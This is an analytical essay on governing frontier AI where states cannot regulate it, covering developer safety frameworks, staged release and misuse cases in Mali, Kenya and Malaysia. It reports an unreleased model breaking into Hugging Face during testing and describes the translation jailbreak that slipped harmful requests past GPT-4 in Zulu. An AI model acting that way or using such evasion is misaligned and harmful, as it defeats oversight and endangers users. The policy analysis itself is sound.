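# Frontier AI models in countries that lack the capacity to regulate them

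## Why a country may be unable to regulate a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. General-purpose means the same model can draft a contract, write software, translate a leaflet and answer a question about a fever, whereas older systems did one job each. The frontier moves as the technology improves, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for size or training compute.

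Very few organisations can build a frontier model. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91 per cent of them. These figures include models below the frontier, and production of frontier models is even more concentrated. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, so most governments face models that their citizens, companies and ministries already use but that somebody else makes.

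A country that lacks the capacity to regulate frontier models is often a rule-taker, living under rules or company decisions made elsewhere with little say in them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, and that none of them was African. Ghana and Cameroon joined as observers only in 2025, after the negotiators had adopted the text. A government that borrows its standards can still know what AI its hospitals are using and step in when something fails, but its ability to do so depends partly on how the model entered the country.

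### How a frontier model reaches a country

The simplest way for a frontier model to reach people in a country is through a consumer app. A person downloads a chatbot and accepts terms set by a company abroad, with no local firm in between. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine, the local authority can write to the developer or warn the public. It may also be able to make app stores or network operators block the service, but they cannot correct the answer.

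Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. In this case, the authority can hold the business responsible. If a bank's customer assistant misleads borrowers, for example, the banking supervisor can question the bank. But the bank did not train the model and cannot inspect it, so it can answer only for how it used the model, including what it tested, what it told customers, and whether a person checked the output.

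With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The United Nations panel points out that this appeals to governments because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot revoke access. But the developer also cannot see how people use the model or intervene when they misuse it, and users can remove safeguards by further training. Responsibility then rests with whoever runs the copy. A regulator can easily find a hospital running a copy but not a fraudster using a rented server, and no company abroad can switch the fraudster's copy off.

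The remaining route is an agreement between a developer and an institution such as a ministry or a university. This gives the state a named counterpart and a contract, which can include duties that no statute imposes, such as reporting faults or allowing local testing. This is awkward because the state becomes both customer and supervisor. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that only 26 per cent of 135 countries had a framework for fair and accountable public procurement of AI, and only 18 per cent had one requiring governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems.

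Which route matters most in a country depends on which models people there choose. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes many African developers turning from closed American models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini) to open-weight Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. They switch because the Chinese models carry no per-use fee and can be adapted and run on the developers' own infrastructure. Loyalty to China has little to do with it. The makers of Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model, built it on Qwen 3 and then used Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which is useful where many people read poorly.

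Munga's broadest figures are worldwide. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, developers have made more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen, compared with 83,000 of Google's models. Those totals leave out the apps that ordinary users have on their phones, so they do not show whose models Africans use most. But a shift towards open weights changes the regulator's problem, because this way of using a model gives the foreign maker the least control and the local operator the most.

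### The four parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to know which products are in use, evaluate them, respond to harm and compel their makers to act. A state can have only some of these abilities. A hypothetical case is a health ministry in a lower-income country where clinics have started using AI assistants that suggest diagnoses and doses in the main local language.

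Suppose a ministry has a good testing laboratory, the legal power to ban unsafe products and an emergency team, but no register of software. One hospital has bought an assistant bundled into its records system, nurses in the north use a free app on their own phones, and a charity runs its own tool on downloaded weights. The laboratory tests none of these because its staff do not know they exist. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, describes a similar situation in real governments. He writes that AI seldom enters through a single national decision and instead accumulates through procurement systems, vendor platforms and office software.

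Now give the ministry a complete register and take away the testers. It knows that 140 clinics use the same assistant, and its only evidence that the assistant is safe comes from the developer, who tested mostly in English. This is the ordinary condition of governments, rich ones included. According to the United Nations panel, most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, companies largely design the tests of their own products, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The World Internet Conference looked at 24 countries, only three of them lower-middle- or low-income, and judged that fewer than 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for red teaming and safety audits. (Red teaming means trying deliberately to make a system fail.)

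A country may be able to test a model but lack the power to regulate its developer. Suppose testers discover that an AI assistant used in the country's clinics confuses two drug names in the local language. The ministry can tell its own clinics to stop using the assistant, but it cannot make the developer correct the fault or hand over records, because the developer holds no licence and has no office or assets in the country. The developer may fix the fault if asked, as companies often want to, but this depends on its goodwill. The same gap between testing and enforcement exists in much wealthier countries. Of nine dedicated AI regulators that Schwab and colleagues recorded, five have no enforcement powers, including the safety institutes of the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany.

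Finally, suppose the developer replies within a day and repairs the model. The bad advice has still been circulating for three months. The ministry has no channel through which clinics report injuries, no record of which patients received which dose, and no money for follow-up. It lacks the capacity to respond, which has less to do with AI than with the general strength of the state. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than twenty government agencies, led to a declaration of national emergency and cost about 2.4 per cent of a year's gross domestic product. Costa Rica is not poor by world standards, and the same shock would do more damage in a state with smaller reserves.

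Knowing which models are in use is probably the cheapest capacity to build, since a register needs a form, a few officials and a rule that public bodies must fill it in. Testing and response also depend on this knowledge more than on any other capacity. Compelling compliance is harder, because it can fail even when the ministry is competent.

### Laws that are missing, unenforced or out of reach

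A ministry may be unable to compel a developer because no law applies. Schwab and colleagues searched South Africa's statutes, guidance and strategies and found no provision directed at general-purpose AI. The government had withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Chile and Nigeria had bills but nothing in force. A parliament can fill this gap by passing a law, though that may not be enough in practice.

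A country may also have a law that nobody applies, and more legislation will not help if the ministry has no inspectors. Adams and colleagues looked for government action behind each framework they recorded and found some in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South, by which they mean the economies that the United Nations classes as developing. Their index relies on public evidence, so it will miss activity in governments that publish little. It found that 70 countries had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 a system for monitoring and evaluation. Some laws are also drafted in ways that make them harder to enforce. Of the 39 absolute bans that Schwab and colleagues found, 27 name no means of detecting a breach.

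Finally, a country may have a law in force and a competent authority, but the developer may be beyond its reach. More money does not solve this problem. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions that bear on general-purpose AI, but none of them places a duty on the company that provides the model. In Kenya, a 2026 bill would require providers to assess and test their systems. It was still in committee when Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting data. If it passes, Kenya will have a law, but whether a company with no office in Nairobi obeys it will depend on what the company could lose in Kenya, such as paying customers or a government contract.

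Regulators that cannot regulate a model directly can still act on firms they already supervise. In 2026 guidance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates told licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Japan's procurement guideline works similarly on companies that sell to the government. This method is quick, but it is limited by the scope of the existing rules. A bank supervisor has no authority over a free chatbot, and a duty to report fraud or a data breach does not apply when a model gives bad advice.

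### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

In a mapping published in August 2026, Schwab and colleagues examined how much binding law of this kind exists in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya. None of the twenty hosts a frontier developer, but all have some influence as markets or rule-makers. The mapping defined a frontier developer as a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2025 Californian law. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are notable AI companies, but estimates of their computing power put both below that threshold.

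Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers reviewed official texts, namely statutes, decrees, ministerial guidance, national strategies and bills. They kept documents that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised kind of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed a risk specific to such models. They coded each provision in four areas: systemic risk assessment; model evaluation and verification; prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches; and serious incident reporting. When a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. A language model proposed many of the codings, a researcher checked each of these against the source, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The dataset contains 101 documents, 382 provisions and 205 recorded absences.

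Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are binding. The European Union has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. By the researchers' count, ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. France and Germany are among the ten only because their binding rules come from EU law. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are also among them, and have no comparable outside law that applies to them. The largest class, with 126 provisions, consists of recommendations from bodies that cannot enforce them.

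There is even less law on evaluation. The team found 136 provisions that direct someone to test or verify something, of which six are in binding law and 90 allow self-assessment. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. However, the body of the paper includes Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act among the binding provisions that apply to the company that built the model, so South Korea is best treated as a possible exception. No African or Latin American jurisdiction in the sample has such a duty in force.

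Counting provisions is a crude way to measure law. The researchers made one record for each section of a text, so a wordy statute scores higher than a terse one. They also based their categories partly on the EU's own AI Act, which biases the count towards the EU. Soft law can also influence companies more than its non-binding status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". But this pressure works on firms that need the ministry's favour, and a laboratory in California may not need it.

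For the countries with the least capacity, the larger problem is the sample, which contains no low-income state and only Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa from Africa. Kenya has the lowest score on the team's index of national weight, so almost every country in the region probably falls below the range studied. Poorer states do not necessarily have less law, however. Peru ranks second from last on the same index and has a binding criminal statute, while Japan ranks third and has no binding provision. The mapping therefore cannot show whether Mali or Malawi has more or less law than the countries studied.

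The index by Adams and colleagues fills part of the gap, because it covers 135 countries, with data from November 2023 to September 2025. It counts cases, each of which is one country with an active framework on one topic, such as children's rights or impact assessments. In the Global South, 78 per cent of cases rested on non-binding documents and 22 per cent on binding ones. In the Global North, 42 per cent rested on non-binding documents. The twenty-jurisdiction mapping also has a figure of 22 per cent for binding rules, but this is a coincidence, because the index counts topics under rules about AI of every kind, whereas the mapping counts single provisions about general-purpose models.

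The growth has also been in soft rules. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the average number of topics covered in a Southern country rose from 2.5 to 4.7. Of the 76 cases that gained enforceable rules, nine were in the South, while the EU AI Act alone accounts for 51. Exceptions include Ethiopia, whose 2024 data protection proclamation lets people contest decisions made solely by machine, and the Kyrgyz Republic, whose 2025 digital code gives people a right to object to automated decisions and to appeal to a regulator or court. People can use such rights against the employer or agency that uses a system, but not against the company that trained the model.

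Weak bargaining power probably explains much of Southern governments' failure to compel developers, while shortages of skill and money probably explain much of their failure to know, evaluate and respond. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, rejects the common view that these shortages keep Southern frameworks soft. In another foreword to the index, Dhar argues that these countries lack bargaining power because they must regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot yet replace. The mapping gives Dhar some support, since well-resourced governments such as the British and the Japanese have not bound frontier developers either. But weak bargaining power cannot explain why a ministry leaves its own disclosure rules unwritten or its own inspectors unpaid.

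### Model risk and deployment risk

How much a local authority can do depends partly on the kind of harm. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates two kinds of risk. Model risk comes from what a system is capable of, such as deceiving its users, helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or acting on its own in unsafe ways. Deployment risk comes from how people and institutions use a system in a particular place, so the same model can be safe in one country and harmful in another. Orembo's examples of deployment risk are a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, a welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested.

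AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models by agreement with their makers, work mainly on model risk. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, does not dismiss that work but objects that its remedies assume too much. A transparency report is useful where courts, a data protection authority and a competent press can act on what it discloses. If the imagined health ministry received the same report, it might file it and be no better off.

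The two risks overlap. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. This defect is present wherever the model runs, but it harms people only where they speak those languages. Model risk is also a concern for poorer countries. The panel considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to absorb the damage, so a model that makes cyberattacks easier may do the most damage in a country that had no part in building it.

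The distinction between model risk and deployment risk is still useful for deciding who can act. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can reduce model risk before release, but local authorities can reduce some deployment risk. A health ministry with no power over a foreign company can require a nurse to confirm every dose, test the assistant in the languages its patients speak, and withdraw it from clinics where nobody is qualified to catch a mistake. Anton Leicht, an analyst whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, goes further and concludes that states without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people deploy models, because their attempts to constrain developers will fail. Most of the provisions in the mapping already focus on deployment.

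A health ministry can instruct clinics that deploy a model, but it has no institution to instruct when people use a free app on their own phones. The app's answers then depend on safeguards that the developer chose before releasing it.

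## Developers' safety frameworks and the decision to release a model in many countries

Developers choose those safeguards under a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities make a model dangerous and what protection the company requires before releasing one. The frameworks are voluntary, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A country without such a law can rely only on the developers' frameworks.

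The best-known safety frameworks come from three American companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, in force since July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and its next model, Astra, seemed close to the highest level of hacking ability that the framework defines.

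### From capability threshold to release

Each company begins by defining thresholds, which describe what a model could do that would make severe harm more likely. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with a High and a Critical level for each. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind tracks much the same risks, and adds nuclear and radiological weapons and "harmful manipulation", meaning a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

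Next, the company tests whether the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. If the results are high enough, or unclear, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for deeper work such as trials with human experts. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic no longer commits to particular tests and instead sets out its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. It also provides a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

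The language of these capability tests probably matters little. If a model can explain in English how to make a pathogen more infectious, someone who reads no English can have the explanation translated. Language matters much more when the company then chooses safeguards and checks that they work.

Safeguards include training the model to refuse, running classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), watching accounts for suspicious patterns, and verifying who the customer is. OpenAI's staff list the ways the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm, match a safeguard to each, and decide how to measure whether it works. Google DeepMind estimates the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, considering how well they work, how large the deployment is, what other public models can already do, and how often people have attempted that kind of misuse.

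The frameworks differ in who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they designate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already risky. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version of the framework, welcomes the tighter security but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

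### Whether the country of use enters the decision

None of these steps depends on the country where people will use the model. The thresholds describe the model, and access varies with the kind of user, such as a verified security firm or an anonymous account. This is defensible for the harms these companies have in mind, because an engineered virus can cross borders and a hacker in one country can attack a hospital in another. A safeguard that worked only in rich countries would leave every country exposed. The approach also gives a country with no AI regulator the same protection against bioweapons as the United States, at no expense to that country.

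But the definitions of severe harm are not neutral between rich and poor countries. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That sum exceeds the yearly output of almost every low-income country, so an attack could wipe out a year's income in one of them without meeting the economic threshold, although the casualty threshold would apply anywhere. The 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica would fall far short of the definition.

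OpenAI also tracks only harms that nobody could cause at that scale with older tools and that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. Whether people can remedy a harm depends a good deal on where it happens, but the criterion doesn't take this into account. A country with a working regulator would recall a contaminated medicine, while in a country without one the medicine would go on killing people for a long time.

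Google DeepMind makes a similar assumption about society's defences. It recommends only moderate security against theft for models with dangerous cyber ability, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. For manipulation, it cites the "viability of social defenses". These expectations are reasonable for a country with an incident response team and an independent press, but a country without them would bear more of the risk from a stolen model. Google DeepMind does not specify which societies it has in mind.

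A company could account for the country of release with few changes to its framework. OpenAI reassesses an existing model when deployment conditions change so much that its earlier reports no longer apply, for example when it releases the weights, allows customers to fine-tune the model, or adds significant features. A launch in a country whose main language nobody has tested would fit the same clause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its policy, so the officer might already review an agreement with a health ministry. However, the review would look for catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means such things as the destabilisation of global systems, and a chatbot that gets doses wrong in the local language would not count.

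Developers do take account of individual countries in one way, by responding to their laws. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's transparency act and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A jurisdiction that has legislated therefore gets a document that its officials can hold the company to, but most African countries get none, for the reasons given in the previous section.

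### Country lists, staged release and access to cyber tools

Developers decide where to offer their models separately from their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of countries where their apps and programming interfaces are available, and they turn away customers from elsewhere. They usually leave a country out because of sanctions, local law or security concerns. A health ministry can tell from a list that the company is willing to serve customers in its country, but not whether anyone has tested the model in the languages its patients speak. People can also get around the lists by disguising their location, and the lists do not apply to open-weight models that anyone can download.

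Staged release gives a developer finer control, because it can offer a new model, or its most dangerous functions, to a few users first and widen access as it gains confidence. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example involving a model that is strong in cyber operations. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. By the time of the announcement, the company had paused some of its training and added monitoring that samples every token the model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes.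 Constantin estimates that the monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing.

Two days later OpenAI released the model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to get it within days. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that these testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the United States government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies and planned to widen access later through another programme, Daybreak Blue.

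Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any institution in a low-income country has this defensive access. A national electricity company in Malawi is responsible for critical infrastructure and seems to meet OpenAI's description. But the only government OpenAI identified was its own, and trusted access tends to favour organisations the developer already knows and can verify.

The broadly available version reaches both attackers and defenders, and its safeguards can get in a defender's way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse. Security teams in the group given access to the restricted tools can avoid that problem, but others have to use the version that sometimes refuses their requests. Some of the benefit still reaches people outside the group. If testers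 in the United States find a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker fixes it, a ministry in Lilongwe is safer once it installs the update. But nobody in the group is likely to examine the tax software that a local firm wrote for that ministry.

A developer could address much of this at little expense by reserving places for national incident response teams from countries that cannot pay, and by publishing how many places go to each region. Each new organisation with full access is another possible source of a leak, and a poorly defended one is a greater risk than most. That is a good reason to give weaker teams supervised access on the developer's own servers, or to have a trusted body scan their systems for them, but not to exclude them.

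### Safeguards in languages with little training data

The safeguards on the broadly available version have to work in every language that the model understands. In 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes tested how well safeguards work across languages, in an exercise that Singapore led and Kenya joined. The testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, or tried to get the model to bypass its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the grading varied too, because a language model used as a judge did not always agree with human reviewers. This is a problem for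 developers that hope to check a hundred languages automatically, since the automatic judge may be weakest in the same languages as the model.

In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, of Brown University, machine-translated 520 harmful requests from English, sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and translated the answers back. Fewer than 1 per cent of the requests got past the safeguards in English, compared with 53 per cent in Zulu. Trying each request in several such languages, including Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, raised the success rate to 79 per cent. The likely explanation is that the model had learned enough Zulu to answer the requests, but its safety training was mostly in English and did not carry over.

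GPT-4 is several generations old, and developers have known about the translation trick since that paper appeared, so the 79 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to a model of late 2026. But the United Nations panel found in 2026 that the gap between English and languages with little training data had not closed. Current figures by language are not available for every model on sale, and none of the three frameworks obliges its developer to publish them.

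This is an omission by the companies' own standards. Anthropic expects a developer to make a strong case that people cannot reliably get round its safeguards by jailbreaking. Translating a request into Zulu is a jailbreak that anyone with a free translation tool can try from anywhere, so a safeguard that fails in Zulu is a weakness for Germany as well as for South Africa.

Some dangerous failures in these languages have nothing to do with safeguards. Orembo relates the United Nations panel's finding that machine translation has turned antibiotics into insecticides and confused categories of disease. The user asks an innocent question and the model tries to help, so there is no reason to refuse the request or ban the account. A classifier that screens for weapons or fraud would not flag what looks like an ordinary leaflet about medicine. Only someone who knows both the language and the subject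 is likely to notice the error, and a developer will not find it without testing the quality of medical answers in that language. The frontier frameworks do not provide for such a test, because these errors harm individual patients rather than many people at once.

Adegoke (2026), in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa*, calls the absence of African languages from large language models a major concern for the continent's policymakers and technology leaders. Better training data would help with both kinds of failure, but it would also make a model more capable in those languages, including at harmful tasks, so safety training would have to improve too.

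### The same safeguard in two countries

A made-up example shows how a weak safeguard and weak local defences combine. Suppose people in each of two countries send a model 10,000 requests a month for help with fraud. In country A, where most people write in a language with plenty of training data, the safeguard misses 2 per cent of the requests, so 200 get through. Banks, police and telephone companies stop 80 per cent of the resulting frauds, and 40 succeed. In country B, the same safeguard works less well in the local language and misses 10 per cent, so 1,000 get through. Local defences stop only 30 per cent of the resulting frauds, and 700 succeed.

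The number of successful frauds is the number of harmful requests, times the share that the safeguard misses, times the share of those that local defences fail to stop. In Country B, the first share is five times as large as in Country A and the second is 3.5 times as large, so the same number of harmful requests leads to 17.5 times as many frauds (5 × 3.5).

| | Safeguard misses | Defences fail to stop | Frauds a month |
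|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2% | 20% | 40 |
| Country B | 10% | 70% | 700 |
| Country B, safeguard improved | 2% | 70% | 140 |
| Country B, defences improved | 10% | 20% | 200 |
| Country B, both improved | 2% | 20% | 40 |

If the developer brings its safeguard in B's language up to the standard in A's, it prevents 560 frauds a month, slightly more than B could prevent by building defences as good as A's. The developer can probably make this improvement in months, while a fraud unit and a competent telephone regulator take years to build. With equal safeguards, B would still suffer three and a half times as many frauds as A. To make the two countries equally safe through the safeguard alone, the developer would have to cut its miss rate in B to just under 0.6 per cent, a standard more than three times as strict as in A.

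A developer that looks only at its worldwide average would not see the problem. Suppose A's language accounts for 990,000 harmful requests worldwide and B's for 10,000. The average miss rate is then 2.08 per cent, almost the same as A's.

Weak safeguards in B's language also harm country A. Suppose that each month 1,000 of the people whom the safeguard refuses in A translate their requests into B's language and try again. If one in ten succeeds and A's defences miss a fifth of the resulting fraud attempts, A has 20 more frauds a month, a 50% increase. Country A therefore has a selfish reason to want better safeguards in B's language, even though hardly anyone in A speaks it.

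The example makes an important simplification by treating the safeguard and the local defences as independent. The frauds that get past a good safeguard may be the cleverest ones, which local defences would also find hardest to stop. Even so, small differences at each stage can leave a poor country with a much larger problem because their effects multiply.

### Conditions for each country or one minimum for all

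Developers could set release conditions country by country, which is the only approach that takes account of weak local defences. Before offering a model in a new country, the company would test it in the main languages, name a contact for the authorities, and check that somebody locally can respond when things go wrong. For B, such a rule might require the 0.6 per cent miss rate, or something near it, until local defences improve.

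The objection is that conditions delay access for the people who could gain the most from a cheap tutor or a second opinion on a diagnosis. Delay can also harm health, as the history of medicines shows. Suppose that people in B would also send the model five million ordinary requests a month, and that the developer needs six months to improve its safeguard. Holding the model back until then would prevent up to 4,200 frauds but also block 30 million ordinary requests, or about 7,100 for every fraud prevented. If many of those requests would come from nurses and farmers, the delay would do more harm than good.

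A developer that has to complete a separate test for each of fifty countries will start with the largest markets and may never get to small ones such as Guinea-Bissau. Meanwhile, people there can download an open-weight model whose developer set no conditions.

But a condition does not have to cover the whole model. Astra's release shows that a company can hold back one set of abilities while selling everything else, and a company could also restrict abilities by language. Suppose that 80 per cent of the frauds in B come from one function, such as writing bulk messages in the name of a bank, which accounts for 5 per cent of ordinary use. Restricting only that function for six months would prevent about 3,400 frauds and block 1.5 million ordinary requests. That is fewer than 450 blocked requests for each fraud prevented, about a sixteenth of the number if the whole model were withheld. However,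 the developer must be able to recognise the function in B's language, and its classifiers may be poor there as well. A restriction is easier to enforce when the risky use comes through a business or ministry with its own account.

The other proposal is a single worldwide minimum standard, which every safeguard the developer relies on would have to meet in every language the model can usefully answer in. In the example, capping the miss rate at 2 per cent would cut B's frauds from 700 to 140 and nearly close the translation loophole that hurts A. Countries would not have to wait behind one another, and companies could not skip the small ones. But the minimum would do less for B than a strict local condition, because it would leave B's weak defences as they are.

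A minimum safety standard for each language can also delay a release for everybody if one language out of a hundred fails the test. The pressure to lower the standard would then be enormous. A developer could avoid most of this by translating requests into English from languages where its classifiers are weak, then screening them with its English classifiers until better ones exist. This would use some computing power and add a second or so of waiting, and some mistranslated requests would slip through, but it would still be better than GPT-4's handling of Zulu in 2023.

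Developers' own conduct suggests that delay is a weak objection to testing in more languages. OpenAI delayed the release of Astra by some weeks, for paying customers in its largest markets, to add safety testing for cyberattacks. If a delay of a few weeks was acceptable there, it is hard to call a few days spent running existing jailbreak tests in Hausa, Amharic and Bambara a barrier to access. Developers can also reuse the translated tests, so most of the expense comes only once.

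Enforcing a worldwide minimum standard is the harder problem. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry than it will commit to following alone. Google DeepMind warns that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless all the relevant companies adopt them. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Under these rules, a worldwide minimum could weaken towards whatever the least careful company does. Open-weight models make this worse, since users can remove their safeguards in any language after release.

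A minimum standard for safeguards against misuse is a better starting point than conditions for particular countries, because misuse moves between languages and countries, and a single company can adopt the standard and publish its results without anyone's permission. Country-specific conditions make more sense where an institution such as a clinic or welfare office uses the model. A named person there can confirm that the model was tested, and the contract can let the ministry start with the functions that passed. People using a free app have no such contract, so they depend on the minimum standard.

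## How a usage policy was enforced in Mali, Kenya and Malaysia

Safeguards stop some harmful requests as users make them. For the rest, a developer relies on its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. Its staff look for customers who break the policy and close their accounts. No ministry takes part, and a government may learn of a case in its own country only because the company published it.

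*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, describes a large batch of cases in which people misused its Claude models. The company disrupted this misuse, which included hacking, fraud and weapons development, between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so readers can learn little from them about how common misuse is and nothing about what the company missed. But the entries on Mali, Kenya and Malaysia are detailed enough to trace enforcement from the rule to the ban, and then to ask whom Anthropic told.

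### The rule and the three operations

Anthropic's policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling, including compiling dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents. It also bars customers from using Claude to violate civil liberties or human rights, and from engaging in coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which one person or organisation runs a group of accounts that pose as unconnected members of the public.

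In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude as the main engineer of a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get round that requirement. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented how Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society, so officers might well use the platform to look up people in these groups.

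The Kenyan operation was much smaller. One person had Claude write political posts in batches of fifty, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 general election. Anthropic thought it plausible that the operation was aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement. It concluded that the posts had not reached any real audience.

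In Malaysia, a customer selling election manipulation as a service used Claude to build a platform that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and ran an invented news site. The customer also made up allegations against an opposition politician and several civil society groups. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, though Anthropic's entry does not name a client who paid for them. The customer sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

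Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company says it was not involved in the operation, did not know of it and did not approve it, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026).

### Finding the accounts and judging them

An AI developer can detect an influence operation earlier than a social media company can. X sees the fake accounts when they begin to post, while Anthropic may see someone planning the campaign and drafting its material. Once the material leaves Claude, Anthropic's investigators depend on public information and on what other companies tell them.

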